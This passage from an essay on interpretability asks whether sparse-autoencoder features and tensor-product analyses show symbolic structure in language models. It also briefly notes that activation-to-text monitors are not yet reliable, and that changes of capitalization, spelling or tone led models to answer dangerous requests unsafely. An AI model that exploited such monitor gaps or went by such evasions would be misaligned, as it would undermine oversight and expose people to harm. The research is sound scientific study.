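Here e_i is the direction along which the encoder reads feature i, and b_i is a bias. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active features:

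x′ = c + Σ f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction that feature i contributes and c is a constant vector. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Training adjusts all of these directions and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

|x − x′|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|

The first term, the reconstruction error, prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that preserve nothing of the original vector, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features for each vector, a method called TopK.

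For example, suppose two units represent coffee as (1, 0), tea as (−0.5, 0.87) and cocoa as (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, and all the biases are zero. For coffee alone, the encoder's sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, and the decoder returns (1, 0). If coffee and tea are both present, the input is (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder identifies the right two drinks but gives each half its true strength, so the decoder returns a vector half as long as the input.

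The penalty weakens features further. If only coffee is active, with activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, training would settle on 0.9 instead of 1. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders do not in general recover the true features, assuming superposition has the regular geometry that Elhage and colleagues found in toy models. The more a feature's direction interferes with others, the more the autoencoder shrinks it, and some features vanish completely.

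### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method works on a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining features |
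|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which in the largest dictionary is less than one in 100,000.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. It was the most active feature on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of six languages, including Korean and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing a model's behaviour this way is called steering.

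Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on division by zero and on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. Clamping the feature to a high value made the model output an error message for correct code, while clamping it to a low value made the model predict what faulty code would have produced without the fault.

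These features were more than relabelled neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also explained randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons.

### Requirements for a symbol

A direction with a clear label is not yet a symbol of the kind found in the caffeine program. That would require several further things:

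- The same item recurs whenever the thing it stands for comes up.
- The item is atomic, so it does not divide into smaller meaningful items.
- The set of items is unique and complete.
- The network's behaviour follows from operations on these items.
- The items combine into structures, so that the same items in a different arrangement mean something different.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Recurrence is a separate requirement, and the last two requirements on the list concern what the network does with the units.

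The results from Claude 3 Sonnet are good evidence that features recur across contexts. An addition feature was active on the name of a function that added numbers and on the name of a second function that called the first. It was inactive when the second function called one that multiplied instead. A feature that followed particular words would not behave this way. These cases count against a general version of Smolensky's claim that the vehicle of a concept changes with its context.

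However, Templeton and colleagues mainly measured whether the concept was present when the feature was active. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. A symbol has to meet both conditions. The caffeine rule, for example, would fail on any expression about coffee that lacked COFFEE.

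### Features that split and combine

Small dictionaries tend to have broad features, and larger ones divide them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which a larger dictionary splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the larger dictionary can also lose the general concept. For example, it may have one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation. This loss matters because splitting might be harmless if it only added detail.

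Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. An added feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. For example, a dictionary that already reconstructs "hot" at full strength would overshoot with a second "hot" feature. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and found both kinds of feature in the larger dictionaries they examined. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones contained new features as well as finer versions of existing ones.

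Some of the duplicates resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, because the sparsity penalty favours combined features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. To represent a blue square with separate features, the autoencoder has to activate both at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, separate features take up six places in the dictionary and combined ones take up nine, so the full set of combined features may fit only in a large dictionary.

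As a dictionary grows, its code can therefore change from Olah's compositional code, with one unit for red and another for circles, to a local code, with one unit for each combination of color and shape, such as red circles or blue squares. When this happens, adding features makes the description less like a set of basic symbols.

Keeping fewer features active also creates gaps in general features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with one feature for "starts with the letter L" and another for the token "lion". If the "lion" feature already includes the direction for the initial letter, the general feature can stay off when the word is "lion", which researchers call absorption. Anyone who used the general feature to predict how the model handles words beginning with L would miss "lion", and the examples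 that activate the feature would not reveal the gap.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The Einstein feature is therefore not geometrically atomic, but this does not show that the model builds the concept from these parts, and the three together would fit Max Planck just as well. Still, the overlap between the Einstein and "scientist" directions could let later layers treat Einstein like other scientists, as overlapping patterns did for apes in the example by Hinton and colleagues. If so, even a feature with its own label has the internal structure that Smolensky expected of a concept.

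### Dictionaries that differ from run to run

Training starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations may learn different dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a precondition for finding a model's true features, since two runs that disagree cannot both have found them all.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of about 33,000 features for a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many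 of these unshared features had good explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in another run.

Agreement between runs was higher with the older sparsity penalty than with TopK, and it increased with longer training. It fell as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries do not seem to bring runs closer to one correct list.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher reproducibility in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Their dictionaries had 16,384 features, and they matched features by decoder direction alone. Both differences probably raised the figure, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

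The stable features also mattered much more to the model's predictions. When the researchers removed features from the reconstruction, losing stable features harmed predictions much more than losing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those are active. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. The stable features more often concerned phrases and broader groups of meanings.

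When a feature does not reappear, the second autoencoder may be describing the same information in the model along different directions. Suppose a set of activations is spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can describe every point on the circle, using at most two at a time, and so can the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other, so the two dictionaries would share no features under the 0.7 rule, even though they describe the same plane.

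Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the space spanned by one run's unstable features closely approximated the space spanned by another's. This evidence is weaker than the circle example, though. By the researchers' measure, each space covers the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so two of them would overlap a good deal by chance.

They also pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and used them to build new dictionaries. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much of the activations as ordinary dictionaries, so a more reproducible dictionary is possible without much loss, at least for this model. It would still have some limits that come from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them.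 For example, if every hot drink in the training text were also bitter, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish heat from bitterness.

### What the dictionary leaves out

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the active features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest, up to 35%, is reconstruction error. At 35%, the missing part of a typical vector is about 59% as long as the vector's deviation from the average, because length scales with the square root of variance. Some of this error may be noise that doesn't affect the model's output. To test this, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model.

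Such tests went badly in 2024, although published figures often made the results look good. A common measure compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, deleting the activations raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.5. The reconstruction has "recovered" 95% of the loss, yet an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 would undo a great deal of training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly agreed but warned that this conversion is hard to do accurately.

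Inserting one dictionary tests how well it describes a single layer. To explain a whole prediction, researchers need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced a method for this and applied it to an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's feed-forward parts with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an autoencoder, a transcoder has an encoder, a sparse set of features and a decoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward part's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model uses these features in place of the original feed-forward neurons.

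*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that a full replacement model chooses the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of prompts. This is far better than chance, since the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but too low for the features to be a complete account of the model.

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore use a corrected version, the local replacement model, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes. At each layer, they add back the features' error on that prompt, and they freeze attention at its original values. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are accurate, because the corrections would produce it even if the features were random.

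Two scores give useful evidence of how much of the computation passes through features instead of corrections. Researchers calculate both from an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, corrections and predicted token, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another. The completeness score is the share of incoming contributions, weighted by importance, that do not come from corrections. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that starts at the input instead of at corrections. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports average scores of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts, the best of the four designs it compares.

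The second score is lower partly because gaps compound along a path. If features account for 90% of each step, they account for about 66% of a four-step path and 59% of a five-step path. A symbolic program doesn't lose accuracy this way, because each step starts from exactly the symbols the previous step produced. Longer chains of reasoning should therefore be harder to explain with features, even if the features describe each layer fairly well.

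### Whether the model computes with the features

Steering provides causal evidence, but much of it comes from unusual internal states. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value that ordinary text produced. To suppress the code-error feature, they set it to minus five times its maximum, although the encoder cannot output negative values. Geiger and colleagues exclude states that no input produces when they test whether an algorithm describes a network. By that standard, the steering experiments show that the feature directions have suitable effects on later layers, but not that the model normally uses them to reach its answers.

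The evidence for the addition feature is better. When the model had to evaluate code containing an addition function, this feature, at its normal strength, was among the ten that contributed most to the answer. When the researchers clamped it on for code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Later layers therefore seem to use the information this feature carries about the operation.

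An alternative to dictionaries is to describe the model using its own neurons, which need no correction terms because the model computes with them. Tigges and colleagues give this as a reason to study neurons directly instead of through a learned substitute. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. This suggests that some of the early evidence depended on particular architectures. It does not show how much superposition there is in language models, where a complete account of one prediction may still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, as the counts for Gemma 3 showed.

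### A list of features has no structure

Suppose a dictionary has separate features for red, blue, square and circle. An image of a red square and a blue circle would activate all four, but so would an image of a blue square and a red circle. The list of active features therefore doesn't determine which colour goes with which shape. The distributed code for drinks has the same ambiguity.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines conditional binding information as the information a representation carries about the objects beyond which features are present. In the example, the two colours and two shapes can be paired in two ways. If both pairings are equally likely, identifying the correct one takes 1 bit of information, which the list of four features does not contain.

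A dictionary with features for "red square" and "blue circle" would record which color goes with which shape. But those features are not atomic, and the dictionary would need a new one for every combination. A flat dictionary can have atomic features or record which of them belong together, but it has no general way to do both. Fodor and Pylyshyn presented the same choice to connectionists who proposed separate units for "John as subject" and "John as object".

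The language model may still have the missing information. It keeps a separate vector for each token, so the "red" feature may be active on one token and the "blue" feature on another, and attention can combine information from the right tokens. An attribution graph shows some of this, since its nodes belong to particular tokens. But the method freezes attention, so the graph doesn't explain why particular tokens exchanged information. If the model relies on attention to match colours with shapes, the graph doesn't show how it matches them.

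### Useful units that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. Other sciences also accept classifications that are not the only correct ones. A forester can classify woodland by its main species or by the age of its trees, and both classifications can help predict how a fire will spread.

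*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations in physics. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds found quite different features, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 after matching. However, conclusions about where the causally important activity was stayed stable across separately trained physics networks. So a dictionary can support some reliable findings even if its particular features change with the seed.

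This is a good reason to use dictionaries as instruments, but a weaker reason to treat their features as symbols. The caffeine program's own rules test for COFFEE, which gives us a reason to divide its memory in a way that treats COFFEE as a unit. If many dictionaries describe a layer equally well, we need a further reason to think that the model's operations are defined over the features in one of them. Stable features are the best candidates for symbols, because they recur in nearly every dictionary and have the largest effects on predictions.

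Leading research groups have moved away from the original goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical importance. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to safety work that should produce benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

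Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the stated reasons for the change in research approach are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and researchers have to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour as they arise. The change therefore gives some evidence that researchers can do useful work without a full decomposition, but little evidence about whether one exists.

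In one newer approach, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate activations into text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. Lindsey describes such tools as a basis for monitoring models in use, though not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A sentence can express that the square is red and the circle is blue, which a list of features cannot. But the sentence gets its structure from English, so it does not show that the activations have parts arranged in the same way.

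### Whether this amounts to a symbolic redescription

The requirements have fared quite differently so far.

| Requirement | Result for current dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Same item across contexts | Passed by many features, though some have gaps |
| Atomic | Failed by many features, especially in large dictionaries |
| Unique set | Failed, but with a stable core |
| Complete set | Failed |
| Behaviour follows from operations on the items | Passed in part for some prompts; undecided for whole models |
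| Combination by structure | Failed by a list of features; undecided for the model itself |

Chalmers held that a system is truly subsymbolic only if no symbolic redescription of it exists at a higher level. A perfect replacement model would be such a redescription. Each of its features would be a single item that the computation manipulates and that also stands for something, which is what Chalmers meant by a symbol. The original language model would then merely implement a symbolic system. Present replacement models choose the same token as the original model only about half the time, so nobody has shown this for a whole language model. Nobody has ruled it out either, since better dictionaries or different units might do better.

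Even a perfect replacement model would not be enough to establish the kind of symbolic level that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. Its features would influence each other through weighted sums and thresholds, as in Smolensky's hypothesis (9), where each unit means roughly what a word means. Smolensky thought such networks were too simple to answer questions or judge grammar. But a replacement model has far more features than he imagined, and it keeps the original model's attention, which may supply some of the complex operations he thought were missing. Whether a language model has that kind of symbolic level therefore depends on how it represents the relations between its features.

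## Symbolic structure in trained language models

A flat list of features does not show which word is a sentence's subject and which is its object, so a language model that gets this right must record it some other way. McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks do so with tensor product representations, which multiply the vector for each filler, such as a word, by the vector for its role and add up the results. The networks had not been designed to use these representations. The study also bears on a hypothesis that Smolensky, one of its four authors, proposed in 1988.

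### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Suppose a recurrent network has learned to reverse lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half, the encoder, reads the list and produces a vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, writes the reversed list using only that vector, so the vector must record which letters appear and in what order.

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. It tries to reproduce the encoder's vector E with an equation:

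E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Each letter has a fixed vector f, and each role has a fixed vector r. The matrix W and the constant vector b give the result the right size and account for any rotation, stretching or shift the network may have applied to the space. Training adjusts all these numbers to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The researchers then give the decoder the equation's vector instead of the network's and count how often it writes the whole list correctly.

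This could easily fail, because most ways of assigning vectors to lists would violate the equation. For example, if roles count positions from the left, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z.

The researchers have to choose the roles in advance. They tried five schemes on ten copies of the list-reversing network.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Result |
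|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 | Poor |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | 6 | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | Second and third from last | 21 | At least 99.98% correct for every copy |
| Wickelroles | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than bidirectional |
| Bag of words | Present | 1 | Poor |

Reversing a list puts its last letter first, so counting positions from the end is useful to a network that does this task. An equation with left-to-right roles cannot capture this, because it gives the first letter the same role in every list, even though that letter comes out third in a list of three and sixth in a list of six. Wickelroles, which the past-tense network of the 1980s used, did worse than bidirectional roles despite giving the equation far more parameters. A good fit therefore depends on choosing suitable roles, not just on adding parameters.

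The researchers repeated the test with four kinds of network, including transformers, on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. Even the bag-of-words equation worked fairly well when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so the method finds less structure when the task requires less.

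### From lists to language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the vector for the full stop at the end, which can reflect every word in the sentence. They studied seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence or list from this vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the model's own vector or the one produced by the equation. For lists of nouns, the two vectors gave similar results.

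For sentences with more varied structures, the decoder did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own. In the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96% of sentences exactly from the equation's vectors and 71% from the model's. The equation starts from the words and their positions, so its vectors can include details that are less distinct in the model's. The decoder evidently relies on the structure the equation describes, but the 96% score overstates how exactly the model's vectors match that structure.

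A separate decoder also cannot show that the language model uses the structure. The researchers therefore gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the part of the prompt that varied, then let the model answer.

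The best equation used roles designed for each task and assumed that every token's vector also records the earlier tokens. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would include "spy" in a role that means "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". With these vectors, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

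### Moving an adjective

Because the equation is a sum, a researcher can subtract one filler–role product from the model's actual vector and add another, a technique called constituent surgery. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the product for 3 with the one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word without changing it, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

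Editing only the vector for the token concerned was nearly as effective for changes of word, but much less effective for changes of position. The model apparently stores a word's identity mostly in one place but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

An edit might succeed by changing a word's place in the sequence rather than its grammatical role. To check this, the researchers compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth:

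- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

If only word order mattered, an edit made for one kind of sentence should also work on the other. In the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. But in sentences with relative clauses, edits sometimes worked on the other kind too, in one case 61% of the time. So the model's vectors carry grammatical structure, but it is partly mixed with word order.

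### Pairs the equation has not seen

The equation could fit well merely because it has enough dimensions to learn an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of code because nothing in it connects the two pairs.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs of letter and position out of the equation's training data. For example, the data might include C in other positions and other letters in third position, but never C in third position. If the network has no general way of combining letters with positions, the equation can only place letters correctly in the pairs it was trained on, and its results for the rest will be no better than chance. With n letters left to place in n positions, only one of the n! arrangements is right, so chance gives the right one half the time for two letters, a sixth of the time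 for three and about 4% of the time for four.

The equation did much better than this for almost every network, including all seven language models. The exceptions were the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The researchers also built a network with an arbitrary vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted it well on familiar pairs but failed on new ones, which confirms that the test can detect a code without systematic binding. For the language models, success depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needed. Without the penalty, accuracy on the hardest validation examples was zero for the three models checked.

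These results concern combinations the network had already seen, which were left out only when the equation was trained. They do not show that a network can pass Hadley's test of using a word in a position where it has never appeared. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape the vectors only for combinations that occur. For example, a table of word vectors could satisfy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen", but if "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would be arbitrary.

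### Binding by addition

DISCOVER can also fit codes that are simpler than the equation. Bidirectional roles include left-to-right positions, so a good fit with them does not show that a network also counts from the right. The multiplication in the equation does not show that the network multiplies, either. Suppose the network encodes a single word by adding a role vector r to the word's vector f. If we append a 1 to each vector, the tensor product of (f, 1) and (r, 1) contains the entries of f and r as well as their products. The matrix W can then pick out f and r and add them.

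Earlier research had found an additive code of this kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds one label vector to "Alice" and a matching one to "France", then does the same for "Bob" and "Thailand" with a second pair of labels. When asked where Bob lives, the model would then find the country whose label matches Bob's.

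To test this, they swapped the labels on the two countries without changing the countries themselves. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second, as expected if the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's labels as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead of swapping labels had almost no effect.

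Addition works here because each token has its own vector. If the model added all four words and their labels into one vector, the total would be the same whichever country went with Alice. The list-reversing network stores several letters in one vector, so it needs more than addition.

These labels in effect number the pairs in order of appearance. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this signal works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models supplement it by looking for the answer through the word it is paired with and by using a direct pointer to the answer. The study found this mixture in nine models and ten tasks. Combining several imperfect signals is closer to Smolensky's soft constraints than to a conventional program, which would need only one lookup rule.

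### Attention heads that handle variables

DISCOVER describes the vectors that a network produces, but not how the network produces them or what later layers do with them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced more of the process for one simple task. They gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. For example, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone apple stone", which follow ABA, the model should complete "coin grass" with "coin". It was right 95% of the time.

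They identified three groups of attention heads that act in turn:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and mark the third word as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
2. In middle layers, other heads use these marks to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that currently fills that role, here "coin".

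The main test used pairs of prompts in which the examples ended in the same words but followed different rules. Copying the output of the first or second group of heads from one prompt to the other moved the model towards the other rule's answer. Because the word was the same, the copied information must concern the role. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in any group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were off.

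These heads carry out something like a symbolic rule with variables, but the variables are not completely abstract. The outputs of the first two groups mostly reflected whether a word was an A or a B, but also kept some information about which word it was.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied what makes networks learn such variables. They trained small transformers on the same two rules, then swapped each one's internal marks for A and B and measured how often the answer switched to that of the other rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer switched in 5% of cases when there were two rules and in 95% when there were ten.

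Another experiment restricted some tokens to one role during training. When every token had a fixed role, networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but exchanging the marks had almost no effect. With a small vocabulary, such networks also failed when the tokens' roles were reversed. They had learned which tokens tend to be the answer rather than learning the rule.

Networks without attention also developed exchangeable marks, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. This partly answers the question Chalmers left open about how development makes a network systematic. But the small transformers reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads. They applied the rule differently, by rotating the vectors for the two candidate words so that the right one reached the output.

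### When content interferes with form

The argument "All roses need water; all flowers need water; therefore all roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. A system that reasons only from an argument's form should reject it as readily as the same argument about imaginary objects. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that both people and language models let knowledge of the world interfere with such judgments. Psychologists call this a content effect. The paper also describes cases in which changes of capitalization, spelling or tone led language models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests.

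Yang and colleagues suggest that content effects may arise because the model's variables retain traces of particular words, but they did not test this. Whether or not they are right, content effects are compatible with the DISCOVER results. The equation includes a vector for each word, so later layers can respond to "roses" as well as to the role that "roses" fills. A network can therefore have nearly symbolic representations and still process them in ways that no formal rule describes, which is the combination Smolensky needed to escape Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

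The DISCOVER experiments could not reveal much of this. Their syllogisms were about groups such as polite agents and painters, so there was little background knowledge to mislead a model. In addition, a short conventional program could perform each of the six tasks perfectly.

### Pressure on hypothesis (8c)

In 1988 Smolensky expected descriptions at the conceptual level to be only a rough approximation to intuitive skills such as fluent speech. He defended (8c) by arguing that nobody could find conceptual accounts simple enough to use. DISCOVER now provides such an account for a language model's representations in the tasks tested. It describes them formally in terms of words and grammatical roles, and its vectors can replace the model's own with little loss of accuracy, even when the task is to put a sentence into the passive.

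The equation's simplicity has limits. For GPT-OSS, the matrix W alone contains 14.4 million numbers in each layer, and the researchers trained a separate set for every task. Smolensky could treat these numbers as part of the mapping from patterns to concepts, which he always expected to be messy. But (8c) is about the whole intuitive processor, and the equation leaves out the steps that produce the vectors and the steps that turn them into an answer.

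His claim (8b), that concepts are patterns over many units, is better supported. Constituent surgery changes every number in a vector, and no single number has to stand for a word or a role. The coffee example fits less well, because in the equation a word contributes the same filler vector regardless of the words around it. However, the nouns in most of the sentences were occupations such as "spy" and "poet", whose meanings would hardly change from one sentence to the next.

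Like Smolensky in 1988, McCoy and colleagues reject the choice between eliminating symbols and implementing them exactly. Their view, which they call "limitivism", is that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but realize them only approximately. They cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits, which is high but well short of perfect. They also cite the sentences that the decoder reconstructed better from the equation's vectors than from the model's own, as if the equation's vectors were a cleaner version of a structure the model has only roughly.

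The second result supports them more strongly. Edits can fail because the equation is inaccurate or the chosen roles are wrong, even if the network's own structure is exact. Those errors are a less likely explanation for why a decoder trained on the real vectors does better with the vectors the equation produces.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy, divide the work differently, using symbols to describe the problem that a mind solves and networks to explain how the mind solves it. Researchers used to argue that minds must be symbolic because people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Networks now do much of this too, so Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such abilities no longer show that the mind works by manipulating symbols. In support of this division, they note that networks have shown these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic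 systems, such as language and code.

They allowed that symbols might regain a place in the second kind of explanation if networks turned out to succeed by implementing symbolic systems. The DISCOVER results and the attention heads in Llama are evidence that networks partly implement such systems. A network's success is therefore weaker evidence that symbols are unnecessary, because the network may have succeeded by learning something close to them.

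A stricter test of (8c) would check whether GPT-OSS makes the same mistakes when it works from the equation's vectors, since the laws of circuits could not predict the mistakes of Smolensky's 1986 model. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, but the DISCOVER scores count only correct answers, so they do not show whether the mistakes match.
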